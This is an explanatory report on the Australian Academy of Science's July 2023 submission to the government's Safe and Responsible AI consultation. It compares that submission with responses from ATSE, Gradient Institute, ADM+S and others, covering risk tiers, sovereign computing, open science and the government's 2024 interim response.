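# The Australian Academy of Science's submission to the 2023 Safe and Responsible AI in Australia consultation

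## What the government asked in June 2023

The Australian Academy of Science is an independent body of elected scientists that gives advice on science. In July 2023 it sent the Australian government a short submission on how the country should handle artificial intelligence (AI). The submission responded to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government had asked mainly about regulation, but much of the Academy's reply was about science itself, including research funding and computing power.

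Australia has five such bodies, known as learned academies. Besides the Academy of Science, they are the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia and the Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences. They give joint advice on national policy through the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA). Each can also give its own views, and several did so on AI.

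### How the consultation came about

The June 2023 paper followed an unfinished attempt by the previous government, which had consulted on AI and automated decision-making in March 2022 through a taskforce in the prime minister's department. The taskforce planned to publish a discussion paper on possible reforms but never did, according to HSF Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023).

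In early 2023, after ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, the National Science and Technology Council, which the prime minister chairs and which advises the government on science and technology, commissioned an independent report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other media). ACOLA ran the project and drew on three of its members: ATSE, the Academy of the Humanities and the Academy of Science. A later statement, the Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024), dates the Academy's advice to the Council on the opportunities and risks of generative AI to March 2023. This advice was very probably its contribution to the same project. So the Academy had already advised the government on AI once before the public consultation opened.

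The result was the Rapid Response Information Report *Generative AI*, whose lead authors were Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. All four were fellows of ATSE or the Academy of the Humanities, and Bell was a fellow of both, so ATSE described itself as a co-leader of the report. The Academy of Science contributed expertise but had no fellow among the lead authors. Another 24 experts supplied material for the report, and seven people reviewed it.

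The Council had asked what opportunities and risks large language models (systems trained on huge quantities of text) and multimodal foundation models (general-purpose systems that also handle images or sound) might bring over the next two, five and ten years. It had also asked what comparable countries had done in response since ChatGPT appeared. The Council wanted an assessment, and the government would still decide what to regulate.

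ACOLA itself thought that generative AI was transformational and that decision-makers and the public did not yet understand it well enough. Its board chair, the economist Richard Holden, also said that the technology raised questions about whether national policies and legal processes were adequate. In its statement, ACOLA accepted that AI could disrupt a significant number of jobs but predicted, without giving figures, that emerging technologies would create more jobs than they destroyed.

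The government released the report and the discussion paper together on 1 June 2023. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, presented the report as "a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward" and the paper as a way to canvass what the government might do. In *Safe and responsible AI*, he called the problem "a balancing act", with new antibiotics and fraud prevention on one side and the need for safeguards on the other. He also pointed to $41 million in that year's budget for the responsible development of AI, to go through the National AI Centre and a programme for small and medium-sized firms. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* put the budget's investment in responsible AI higher, at $101.2 million.

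### What the discussion paper covered

The paper was 42 pages long, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023). Its purpose was to find gaps in Australia's existing rules and collect ideas for filling them. The department used "governance" to include voluntary tools and business practices as well as law. It used "AI" to mean anything from simple rule-following algorithms to neural networks, and it also included automated decision-making, even where no AI was involved.

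The department excluded from the consultation AI's effects on the labour market and skills, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses, but included technology with both civilian and military uses. The Academy's submission still treated skills as one of the main things the government should consider.

Concern about uptake motivated the consultation. The government had classed AI as a critical technology in the national interest, but Australian adoption remained relatively low, as Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) noted. The department attributed this to a lack of public trust in AI. Mellis and Thomas (2023), two lawyers at MinterEllison, set out the reasoning in *An AI balancing act*: people will not accept AI widely until they trust it, and they will not trust it until the rules visibly deal with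 its risks. On this view, regulation is partly a way to increase the use of AI. It was also meant to give businesses enough certainty to invest.

The department then surveyed existing law. Australia had no statute written specifically for AI, but some general laws applied to it depending on how it was used. The Privacy Act 1988 applies when a developer uses personal information to build a system, and the Australian Consumer Law applies when a company sells one as a consumer product. Some sectors also had their own rules. For instance, software that works as a medical device falls under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989. A review of the Privacy Act, already under way, covered automated decisions. Australia also had the AI Ethics Framework of November 2019, with eight voluntary principles for organisations, and guidance for public agencies, such as the New South Wales government's AI Assurance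 Framework.

Singapore favoured voluntary measures, and the United States had so far relied on voluntary approaches. The European Union and Canada were working on new AI laws, while the United Kingdom had issued principles for its existing regulators to apply. The department saw Australia's choice among these models as constrained. It described Australia as a "relatively small open economy", where rules that diverged from those of its trading partners could cut local firms off from foreign markets and local users off from foreign systems.

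The department used this survey to draw up a list of options, ranging from voluntary to legally binding, which Mellis and Thomas discuss one by one in a companion article. At the binding end were new or amended laws and outright bans. Codes of conduct written by industry could fall anywhere on the scale, since Parliament can attach penalties to them. The list also included technical standards, testing and certification, public education, and "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings in which firms try out new products. Mellis and Thomas expected a mixture of measures, and pointed out that a measure could begin as guidance and become law later.

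### The twenty questions

Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap*, a law firm's note on the consultation, reproduces all 20 questions. The first asked whether respondents agreed with the paper's definitions. Three were about gaps in current arrangements, and one was about foreign measures worth copying. Six covered specific areas, including transparency, the government's own use of AI, and public trust. Two were about the consequences of bans and the systems for checking that products meet standards. The remaining seven were about regulating by level of risk.

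The government asked about bans in two questions. In Question 10, it invited suggestions on "whether any high-risk AI applications or technologies should be banned completely", and on the criteria for deciding which ones to ban and in which contexts. In Question 12, it asked how "banning high-risk activities", such as social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) and some uses of facial recognition, would affect Australia's technology sector and trade.

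Question 14 was the central one: "Do you support a risk-based approach for addressing potential AI risks?" The government also asked respondents who did not, "If not, is there a better approach?" Under a risk-based approach, regulation places stricter requirements on AI systems that could do more harm. The next questions covered the approach's benefits and limits, whether it suited some sectors better than others, and how to fit it into existing checks such as privacy assessments. Question 20, the last, was whether the approach should be voluntary or "mandated through regulation", and whether it should apply to public bodies, private ones or both, and to developers, deployers or both.

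The wording of the questions favoured certain answers. In *Calculated risk*, James North (2023), a lawyer at Corrs Chambers Westgarth, thought Australia was likely to adopt a risk-based model, partly because so many of the questions were about one. He added that the government had not committed itself to anything. Question 11 asked how to raise public trust in order "to encourage more people to use AI", which assumed that the public should trust AI more. Respondents who thought the public was right to be wary had no obvious place to say so.

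*Submission to government* (2023), a personal post written after discussions with the AI Safety Melbourne community, accepted the definitions of AI and machine learning in the government's paper but objected that the paper never defined "safe and responsible AI", the phrase in its title. The post's larger objection was that the government underestimated the existential risk from AI.

None of the 20 questions was about research funding, computing power or the training of scientists. The closest was question 3, in which the department invited ideas for further "non-regulatory initiatives" to support responsible practice. Respondents could discuss the state of Australian science there, and the department also allowed them to raise matters outside the list.

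### The draft three-tier scheme

The department attached a "possible draft" of a risk-based scheme, which according to HSF Kramer drew heavily on the EU's proposed AI Act and a Canadian directive about automated decision-making in government. An organisation would first work out the risk level of its planned application, then take on the duties for that level. Mellis and Thomas give the definitions and examples of the levels. King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of artificial intelligence in Australia* describes the duties for the two upper tiers, and North describes the self-assessment for the lowest tier.

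| Tier | Definition | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor impacts that are "limited, reversible or brief" | Spam filters; general chatbots | A basic self-assessment |
| Medium | High impacts that are "ongoing and difficult to reverse" | Software that rates loan applicants or job candidates; chatbots that direct people to emergency services | A fuller self-assessment; plain-language notices; further risk-management duties |
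| High | Very high impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" | Surgical robots; self-driving cars that make decisions in real time | An impact assessment that outside experts review; published explanations of the system; further risk-management duties |

The definitions are based on how severe the harm would be and how long it would last. They do not mention how likely it is, though most risk assessments would give likelihood as much weight as severity. A surgical robot with an excellent record would be in the same tier as one with a poor record.

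The risk level depends almost entirely on how the technology is used. A chatbot that directs customers to a company's services is low risk, while one that directs citizens to emergency help is medium risk. This approach works well enough for a finished product with a known purpose, but it is harder to apply to a large language model, which might be used in both chatbots and many other products, and whose developer may not know what customers will build on it. The department made this difficulty the subject of question 19. North was concerned about duplication, because if many companies build on the same model, each might have to assess it again under rules that might be inconsistent.

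The scheme had six elements, which would apply to a different degree in each tier: impact assessments, notices to users, human oversight, explanations, staff training, and monitoring with records. North had doubts about several of them. The duty to notify people would apply where AI "may materially affect them", so its reach would depend on how the government defined those words. The department itself conceded that human sign-off on important decisions could be too burdensome where a system makes decisions in bulk, and bulk decisions are a large part of what organisations want AI for. North was also unsure that developers of advanced machine-learning systems could provide real explanations at all.

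The draft was more lenient than the European proposal on the highest-risk systems and somewhat stricter on the lowest-risk ones. The EU planned a fourth category, "unacceptable risk", for practices such as social scoring by governments, and would ban everything in it. Australia's draft had no such category, so a high-risk system could go ahead once its operator had met the conditions. Questions 10 and 12 covered bans separately from the scheme. The EU would impose no mandatory duties on minimal-risk systems, whereas the Australian draft set out at least a basic self-assessment even for a spam filter. The practical effect of this depended on whether the scheme would be mandatory, which was the subject of question 20, because operators could skip a voluntary self-assessment without penalty.

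Each organisation would place its own system in a tier, and a lower tier would mean less work and no outside reviewers. The terms that separate the tiers, such as "ongoing" and "perpetual", are vague enough that an organisation could justify choosing a lower one.

The department at first gave the public until 26 July 2023 to reply. It then extended the deadline to 4 August, the closing date given in the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024.

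## What the Academy of Science told the government

The Academy's letter to the department is dated 26 July 2023, the day the consultation was originally due to close. The Academy's web page for the submission, Australian Academy of Science (2023), gives the date as 28 July.

The Academy opened with the state of Australian science. It wrote that waiting to see how AI would affect science was not viable and that investment was "not optional". The department's initial concern was that Australians did not trust AI enough to use it, but scientists were already taking it up. In its later *Submission to the Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024), the Academy expected AI tools to become essential to most scientific fields within a decade. If that is right, delay would set Australian science back, because it takes years to plan a supercomputer or train a researcher.

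The Academy first recommended a national strategy and guidelines for the responsible use of AI in research and development. It then recommended sovereign high-performance computing, meaning supercomputers and data stores that Australia can run without another country's permission. It also raised the issues of research funding and skills. In January 2024 the Academy said that it "continues to call on" the government to lead on a strategy for AI in science, sovereign computing, and open science, which means making papers, data and methods freely available. That statement links to the July letter and uses the word "continues", so open science was very likely among the original requests too. The letter is short, and most of the Academy's detailed reasoning is in documents it published between February 2024 and December 2025.

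### A strategy and guidelines for research

In its July 2024 submission, the Australian Academy of Science asked the government to lead the writing of guidelines on using AI in research, together with researchers. This was the request closest to the consultation's subject. The Academy warned that without guidelines, researchers could use a language model to write a paper or thesis and present it as original work, or use AI to fabricate data. Some of this material gets into journals, and models trained on those journals pass the errors on to other researchers, which the Academy called "pollution". Because funders often rely on publication and citation counts, fraud could also distort decisions about research funding.

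Some rules already existed when the Academy wrote its letter. The Australian Research Council, a government funding agency, had published a policy on AI in grant applications and their assessment less than three weeks earlier, on 7 July 2023. The council's *Have your say* describes it as among the first from any research agency. But the policy covered only people who apply for the council's grants or assess applications, so it did not address how a laboratory should check an AI system's analysis of its data. *ARC releases updated policy on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* announced a replacement from 28 April 2026, under which assessors may use AI only to tidy the language and layout of assessments they have drafted.

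In September 2024 the Academy's president, Chennupati Jagadish, confirmed in *Artificial intelligence proposals find the middle ground* (2024) that the Academy had advocated both a national strategy and guidelines. A month later, the Academy said in its *Submission on the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) that the strategy should prepare the science system for AI and set out acceptable uses. It did not name an agency to write the strategy or a budget for it.

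### The case for sovereign computing

By its later account, the Academy argued in the July 2023 letter that computing power and software are essential for developing and adopting AI tools. It made the full case seven months later in a policy brief, *The future computing needs of the Australian science sector* (2024).

Australia has two national supercomputing centres open to researchers. NCI Australia, in Canberra, runs a machine called Gadi, and the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre, in Perth, runs one called Setonix. Users include universities, medical research institutes, and government bodies such as the Bureau of Meteorology and the national science agency, CSIRO. They use the machines for work such as forecasting weather, searching for new drugs and tracking the evolution of COVID-19. The federal government pays for the machines, while users cover most of the running costs. Several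 universities also have smaller systems.

Both national centres received requests for more computing time than they could supply. Every upgrade over the previous decade eased the shortage only briefly, because researchers soon planned larger projects to fill the new capacity. The Academy did not expect the existing machines to last beyond the end of the decade, and Australia had no strategy for replacing them.

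AI increases researchers' demand for computing and changes the type of machine they need. Training a neural network involves huge numbers of calculations that a computer can do at the same time, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs). Many climate and weather models still run better on conventional central processing units (CPUs). Some of these simulations need tens of thousands of CPU cores, the Academy wrote in *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025), and simulating a century can take many months. Australia therefore cannot meet the new demand just by replacing CPUs with GPUs.

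Researchers could rent computing from companies such as Amazon or Microsoft instead. The Academy accepted in the 2024 brief that this works for smaller projects, but said it costs too much for projects with very large datasets. These datasets also take so long to transfer that researchers want them stored beside the computer, and some data cannot leave Australia. The brief contains no figures comparing the cost of renting with the cost of building, which is a serious gap in a case for spending this much public money.

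The Academy concluded that Australia's AI capability would be "entirely dependent on other nations" if the country had no computing power of its own. In July 2024 it called relying on other nations and commercial providers for research computing "unrealistic and reckless". In its *Submission on Australia’s Productivity Pitch, Pillar 3* (2025), the Academy warned that a foreign provider might abruptly change its rules and leave Australian researchers without access. It said researchers already faced long waits for machines abroad and had to put off valuable projects, and that some might leave the country to work where the machines are. By December 2025 it had added the risk of damage to undersea cables.

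As a remedy, the Academy's 2024 brief proposed a national strategy "backed by at least one exascale capability". An exascale computer can do a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second. The first officially measured exascale machine, the US Department of Energy's Frontier, came online in 2022 at 1.1 times that speed.

The Academy admitted that the next generation of supercomputers would cost far more than Gadi and Setonix, and more than the entire national budget for research infrastructure. It therefore proposed that Australia host a shared machine for Asia and the Pacific, which regional partners would help to fund. It thought Australia's political stability, network links and renewable energy made it a good location. But sharing the machine would weaken the claim to sovereignty, since partners who had helped pay for it would expect computing time and probably a say in how it was run.

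In June 2025 the Academy asked for up to $2 billion over ten years for a national programme to upgrade the existing facilities. It also proposed, again, co-investment in an exascale machine. According to InnovationAus' *Scientists push government for $2bn supercomputing plan*, the Academy rejected a notional $100 million as too little.

The brief came from a roundtable the Academy held in November 2023. Participants included the directors of NCI and Pawsey and many scientists whose work depends on large computers. They know better than almost anyone how overstretched the machines are, but they would also be the first to benefit from new ones. The Academy noted that the brief did not represent the participants' views.

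Australia would still depend on other countries even if it owned the computer. One Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and the Academy conceded in December 2025 that Australia might fund a new facility and then be unable to obtain the parts. A domestic supercomputer would protect researchers from losing access to a machine already in operation, but not from a supplier refusing to sell them the next one. It also would not supply a model. The Academy complained in June 2025 that Australia relied on foundation models from overseas, which reflect other countries' data and biases. To change that, Australia would also have to train its own models, or at least adapt foreign ones.

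The computing argument is mainly about competitiveness. In the February 2024 brief, the Australian Academy of Science warned that underinvestment would weaken Australia's economy, cause scientists to leave, and result in missed collaborations and gaps in national security. National security is a kind of safety, but the department was mainly concerned with harms that AI systems do to the people they affect, and none of these consequences is such a harm.

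The Academy made a more direct connection to safety in October 2024, when it described sovereign capability as part of Australia's ability to regulate AI. This argument has some merit, because a regulator needs advisers who understand how the systems work and have computers to test them on. But testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training one, so Australia could build up that capacity without an exascale machine. Testing also requires the developer's cooperation if the model is not public. Protecting sensitive data is a better safety argument for onshore computing, though commercial data centres in Australia could provide some of the same protection.

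### Fundamental research and skills

In later submissions, the Academy explained why it wanted to raise skills. In July 2024 it predicted a shortage of workers with AI skills, especially over the following five years, and intense competition for them in Australia and overseas. It also said that many scientists knew too little about data and AI to use the new tools well. It wanted research students to learn how to evaluate the tools, and established scientists to learn how to write prompts, how AI works and how to use it responsibly. The Academy's *Submission to Jobs and Skills Australia’s Generative Artificial Intelligence Capacity Study* (May 2025) called for better AI skills across the whole scientific workforce.

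The Academy's case for fundamental AI research, meaning work on the methods themselves, is less developed. In October 2024 it asked the government to increase investment in the field as part of a plan for sovereign capability. It argued that Australia needs its own scientific knowledge to take part in developing AI and to manage AI's adoption in the national interest. It did not say which research questions should come first or how much money they needed. For example, it did not distinguish research into why models fail from research into making them faster, although the first would do more for safety.

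Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, estimated in a joint report that generative AI could add as much as $115 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030, as iTnews reported in *Adoption of generative AI could unlock billions for Australia*. The gain would depend on how quickly industries adopted the technology and how well workers moved to new tasks. This supports the Academy's argument about skills more than its argument for domestic research or computing, since a firm can adopt a foreign model.

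### The case for open science

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on Open Science in 2021. The Academy wanted Australia to implement it, and in January 2024 gave a reason specific to AI. Models are trained on the data available to their developers, and many peer-reviewed papers and scientific datasets are behind paywalls, so a model may learn less from them than from whatever is free online. Opening up the research would give AI systems more reliable training material.

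This argument bears on safety because a model that gives wrong answers about a drug or a chemical can hurt someone, and better sources should make such errors less likely. But an Australian policy would probably have a small effect. Australian research is a small part of the world's scientific literature, and papers from other countries would stay behind paywalls. Developers can also pay publishers for access. Even a model trained on good papers can get their findings wrong, and peer review does not catch every bad paper. The Academy's warning about fraudulent research polluting AI models applies to free journals as much as to expensive ones.

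Open science is also hard to reconcile with the call for sovereignty. If Australian data are free for anyone to use, a large American or Chinese company can train on them as easily as an Australian university can, and it has more computing power. The consultation was poorly suited to settling such questions because the department had excluded intellectual property from its scope.

The Academy later shifted its emphasis from papers to data. In its 2024 and 2025 submissions, it argued that much Australian data was inaccessible or in incompatible formats, and that this held back AI tools designed for Australian needs. It recommended the FAIR principles, that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. From October 2024 it also recommended the CARE principles, which give Indigenous peoples authority over data about them. This authority is an important limit on openness, since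 a community may have good reason to keep some data out of an AI model. The Academy's later argument was more about making AI useful to Australia than about making it safe, although it also expected open data to improve transparency and accountability.

### Regulation, bans and scientific advice

In these recommendations, the Academy of Science did not say whether it supported a risk-based approach, which the department had asked in question 14. It also did not address the draft three-tier scheme or whether the scheme's duties should be binding. ATSE did discuss the level of regulation in its own submission. The Academy of Science supported an AI Act in October 2024, but it was responding to a different government paper that set out specific legal options, so that response is not evidence of its view in July 2023.

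The recommendations do not answer the department's two questions about bans either. In asking for a strategy, computing and open science, the Academy names no use of AI that the government should ban or restrict. The guidelines would discourage some conduct, such as fabricating data, but would apply to researchers and not have the force of law.

In January 2024 the Academy said it looked forward to continuing to bring experts together and advise the government. None of the three calls it repeated that month was for a new scientific body for AI or a duty on ministers to consult scientists before making rules. The Academy hosts the International Science Council's regional focal point for Asia and the Pacific, and it suggested that Australia could use this network to strengthen AI governance in neighbouring countries.

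## How other academies and research bodies answered

The department received more than 500 submissions and published 448 of them, according to HSF Kramer (2023). ATSE, the academy for technology and engineering, dated its reply 26 July 2023, the same day as the Academy of Science's letter. ATSE proposed amendments to the draft three-tier scheme, while the Academy of Science mostly asked for things that science needs, such as computing power and skills.

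Other academies had already contributed to the debate. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences had answered an earlier government consultation, as its *Academy responds to consultation on AI ethics framework* records. The Australian Academy of the Humanities had helped produce the generative AI report. Its page on that report, *Why the humanities are essential to artificial intelligence*, lists risks from AI in policing, health and social services, and from routine uses that reproduce existing inequalities.

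Research Australia (2023), the peak body for health and medical research, also replied to the department. According to its summary, *Responsible AI in healthcare*, it endorsed a risk-based approach in health care and supported the Therapeutic Goods Administration's existing role in regulating AI in medical devices. It asked for dedicated research into where AI creates risks in health care and how to reduce them.

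### ATSE's amendments

ATSE's *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI Practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023) called the tiered model "fundamentally the right approach" and made six recommendations for improving it.

ATSE's first recommendation was that Australia's rules should be consistent with the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and able to adapt as the technology changes. The OECD principles cover fairness, transparency, accountability, safety, and benefits to people and the planet. ATSE thought Australia's voluntary principles already aligned with them, so this recommendation would have changed little in substance.

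ATSE's second proposal, which would have changed more, was to extend the tiers to systems still in development, with duties light enough not to stifle research. The generative AI report divides AI development into six steps, only two of which happen at or after public release. Regulating only finished products would therefore miss the stage at which developers choose training data and run their tests.

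ATSE proposed barring developers from testing a product where they could reasonably foresee large or irreversible effects on people or critical systems, including government services. It did not ask for a list of banned uses. Read strictly, the rule would keep new surgical robots out of use, because they must first be tried on patients and some permanent injuries are foreseeable in any such trial. ATSE presumably did not mean to forbid these trials, so the government would have had to decide how likely the harm must be before the rule applied.

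Two of ATSE's other recommendations were about data. Under the draft, a system's tier depended on the effects of its outputs. ATSE wanted it to depend on the sensitivity of the system's data as well, since AI tools may hold medical results, student assessments or private searches. A tool that gives harmless advice could then move up a tier because of the records it holds. ATSE was especially concerned about data on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, which others have often misused without permission. It also wanted any system operating in Australia to meet Australian privacy and security rules, wherever its servers are. It did not explain how a regulator would enforce those rules against a company with no presence in the country.

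### The recruitment example

The remaining two recommendations were about how to rate systems and how to monitor them. ATSE wanted ratings to reflect what a system does, whatever its developer intended. For example, software designed to show people relevant advertisements may feed an addiction by repeatedly showing gambling advertisements to people prone to it. Sidley noted that the draft put personalised shopping recommendations, a similar kind of software, in the low tier.

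ATSE's main example was recruitment software. If the software picks an unsuitable person, the company suffers some inconvenience and a small cost. But an applicant whom it wrongly rejects again and again loses income and opportunities, and their mental health may suffer. This can easily happen when many employers buy the same product, because an applicant it misjudges at one firm will probably be rejected by the next.

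The draft put hiring software in the medium tier, where employers would assess the risk themselves, although they had less to lose than the people affected. ATSE wanted experts in AI ethics and representatives of those people to evaluate the ratings too.

European lawmakers gave hiring software a higher risk rating. Recital 57 of the EU AI Act treats recruitment and selection systems as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's careers and livelihoods. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool may be high-risk under the draft guidelines if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

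In the medium tier, a rejected applicant would at least receive an explanation, but ATSE argued that explanations of individual decisions could fail to reveal a systematic bias. Suppose software screens 1,000 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, passes 300 from the first and 150 from the second, and tells the rest that their work histories have too many gaps. Each explanation may be accurate, and no applicant can see anything wrong, because each sees only one decision. The totals show that applicants from the second group are half as likely to pass, and someone can then ask whether gaps in a work history matter for the job.

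Explanations are even weaker if the AI system writes them, since nobody may be able to check them against how it reached the decision. ATSE therefore recommended continual reporting of medium-risk systems' results across all their decisions. Applicants could also use these results as evidence when they challenge a rejection.

Under the proposal, an employer would have to collect more of the sensitive data that ATSE wanted to protect, because it can compare pass rates by race or disability only if it knows which applicants belong to which group. ATSE did not discuss this difficulty. A gap in pass rates also does not prove bias if the groups differ in qualifications.

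### Objections to the tiers

Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and ethics, argued against using preset risk tiers. In its submission of 26 July 2023, Lachlan McCalman, Tiberio Caetano and their co-authors argued that risk is not one-dimensional. A system may be likely to discriminate unfairly but unlikely to spread misinformation, and one rating cannot express both. Different risks also need different controls, so under preset tiers a firm would pay for some safeguards that did not reduce its system's actual risks and lack others that it needed.

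The medium tier, for example, included both hiring software and chatbots that direct people to emergency services. Comparing results between groups is a sensible check on the hiring software, but the main danger with the chatbots is that they send someone to the wrong place.

Gradient Institute also warned that companies might have to satisfy both an AI law and the existing rules of their sector, and that the two could conflict. It added that companies might alter their products just enough to fall outside the legal definition of AI. Gradient preferred to apply and update the laws that already govern each use, such as vehicle safety rules, privacy law and anti-discrimination law.

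The Actuaries Institute, a professional body for specialists in financial risk, made a similar case. It called for a list of the risks that AI creates or worsens and a menu of possible controls (Actuaries Digital, *AI Regulation*, 2023). Regulators would match controls to risks and impose a control only where the reduction in risk justified its cost. The Institute had serious concerns about the tiers but thought a risk-based approach could work. The department's question about a risk-based approach did not separate support for the approach from support for the tiers, so a "yes" from the Institute and a "yes" from ATSE would have meant quite different things.

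The most detailed of these responses came from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which spans nine universities. In *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) offered "qualified support" for a risk-based approach. Their co-authors included Jean Burgess and Julian Thomas, both lead authors on the generative AI report. Kimberlee Weatherall also contributed to Gradient's submission, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

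Weatherall and colleagues liked the idea of making firms look for harms before releasing a system, but they thought firms would do this properly only if they faced consequences for failing. They wrote that some harms from AI had no legal remedy in Australia and that regulators were short of money and staff. The EU, by contrast, was adding its AI Act to a much broader set of laws under which people could already seek redress.

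The centre also found anomalies in the definitions. The draft seemed to put brief harms in the low tier, even though a brief harm can be severe. If an agency wrongly stops someone's welfare payments, the harm looks "reversible" because the agency can restore them later, but by then the person may have missed the rent and become homeless. The centre suggested that three tiers might be too few and pointed to Canada's directive on automated decisions, which has four.

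Weatherall and colleagues also doubted human oversight, one of the scheme's main safeguards. People find an automated process harder to supervise as it becomes more complex, and a human sign-off at the end can distract attention from faults in the software. With a self-driving car or a satellite avoiding debris, waiting for a human could make an accident more likely. The researchers also noted that the draft had no requirement for data quality.

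### Frontier models

Gradient Institute was more concerned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers improve these models largely by training them with more computing power, and the models then gain abilities that nobody designed. The institute cited research suggesting that language models could already help people make chemical weapons and might make cyberattacks easier. Testing cannot rule out such abilities, because nobody can try every possible prompt. A developer could allow only the prompts it had already tested, but the model would then be little better than a lookup table.

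If this is right, the danger exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model, and a scheme that rates uses starts too late. Gradient Institute wanted the government to regulate the development of models, as it does for medicines and genetically modified organisms. Developers would have to show that a frontier model posed no danger to public safety before releasing it, but the institute did not want to ban all such models. Since the harms could cross borders, it also wanted Australia to lead work on global safety standards and suggested sponsoring a resolution at the United Nations.

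This requirement is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind it. If no test can show that a dangerous ability is absent, no developer can prove that its model is safe, and the rule becomes a ban in practice. The comparison with medicines suggests a solution, because drug regulators accept good trial evidence and do not demand proof that a drug will never hurt anyone. Gradient Institute left the acceptable level of risk to be set by future standards. In September 2025, Gradient Institute (2025) told the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that it still thought conventional regulation was a poor fit for advanced AI.

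Weatherall and colleagues wrote that no company in the supply chain for large models, whether developer or customer, knows enough to manage all the risks. A use that is low-risk today may become high-risk when the developer upgrades the model. They wanted a way to collect reports of harm and pass them to whoever can act on them.

### What a defender of tiers can reply

A government could rate each system by its worst risk, use that tier to decide how much scrutiny the system needs, and still choose controls case by case from a menu like the one the actuaries proposed. The scheme would be less simple, but the objection to one-dimensional ratings would be much weaker.

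The ADM+S submission has a good answer to the worry that firms will rate their own risks too leniently. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that regulations could class certain uses as higher risk by default. A firm could still claim a lower rating if it recorded its reasons and a responsible person endorsed them. For instance, hiring software might be rated higher risk by default, but an employer that used it only to schedule interviews could argue for a lower rating. Firms would know in advance roughly how their uses would be rated, and those wanting lighter duties would have to justify them.

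Gradient's preference for relying on existing law also has a weakness, because this protects people only where a suitable law exists and a regulator has the resources to enforce it. The ADM+S researchers found gaps in both the law and regulators' resources. A general scheme would at least give every firm some duties while the government filled those gaps.

The draft doesn't mention frontier models, which is a reason to add rules for them but not an argument against using tiers for ordinary products. The European Parliament was already proposing separate duties for developers of foundation models within the EU's risk-based law. The concern about duplication is harder to answer, because an AI medical device already has to satisfy the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and a second assessment under a general scheme might add cost without making patients safer.

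### Research, bans and expert advice

ATSE connected research to regulation more directly than the Academy of Science did in its main requests. It argued that underinvestment in domestic AI research would impair Australia's ability to regulate systems developed abroad and to build its own. It also wrote that AI used in Australia would need to be based on Australian data and models, which, taken literally, would exclude most of the leading systems.

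ATSE did not ask for research money in any of its six formal recommendations, or for a supercomputer anywhere in its submission. Its later statement, *Made in Australia*, proposes "AI factories" with high-performance computing, located alongside research institutions. The ADM+S researchers wanted guaranteed access to foundation models for Australian researchers, and national infrastructure for auditing AI systems from outside.

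Weatherall and colleagues did not name any uses of AI to ban. They thought deciding what to ban needed a public conversation, like earlier ones about cloning and gene editing, in which the affected groups could take part.

Gradient and the actuaries wanted a central expert body to help existing regulators, because AI specialists are scarce and each regulator would struggle to hire its own. Weatherall and colleagues warned against relying only on an advisory body, which cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. They preferred a unit attached to a powerful ministry, and wanted the government to call on the learned academies more regularly.

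| Body | Risk tiers | Bans | Research and computing | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Science | No position in its main recommendations | None proposed in its main recommendations | National strategy, sovereign computing, funding and skills | No new body in its main recommendations |
| ATSE | Supports them, with amendments | No banned uses; would bar dangerous tests | Investment in Australian AI research and skills | Ethics experts and affected people to evaluate ratings |
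| Gradient Institute | Opposes preset tiers | No blanket ban; frontier developers must show safety before release | Investment in safety standards and ways to verify compliance | Government body with technical expertise |
| ADM+S | Qualified support for a risk-based approach; three tiers may be too few | Public conversation first | Access to foundation models; infrastructure for audits | Unit in a powerful ministry; more use of learned academies |

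## What the government took up, from the interim response to 2026

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the consultation received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and the government also heard from 345 people at online town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. The government concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It would therefore consider mandatory guardrails, meaning legally binding duties such as testing and disclosure, for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings.

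This commitment was weaker than it sounds. In one passage the Australian Government said it would focus immediately on what mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another on whether they were appropriate at all. It started work straight away on a voluntary safety standard for businesses and, with industry, on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material.

### What the interim response adopted

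The government found a consensus among respondents that a risk-based approach was appropriate, and made that approach a guiding principle. Respondents disagreed about how to apply it, including whether risk assessments should be voluntary and whether outsiders should carry them out. The government did not settle these questions or adopt the draft three-tier scheme, and it said it still had to define "high risk" for Australia. The principle owes little to any respondent, because the department had proposed it first.

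Industry groups generally preferred to amend or clarify existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. Not every research body fit this pattern. Gradient Institute, for example, had argued for updating the laws that already govern each use of AI.

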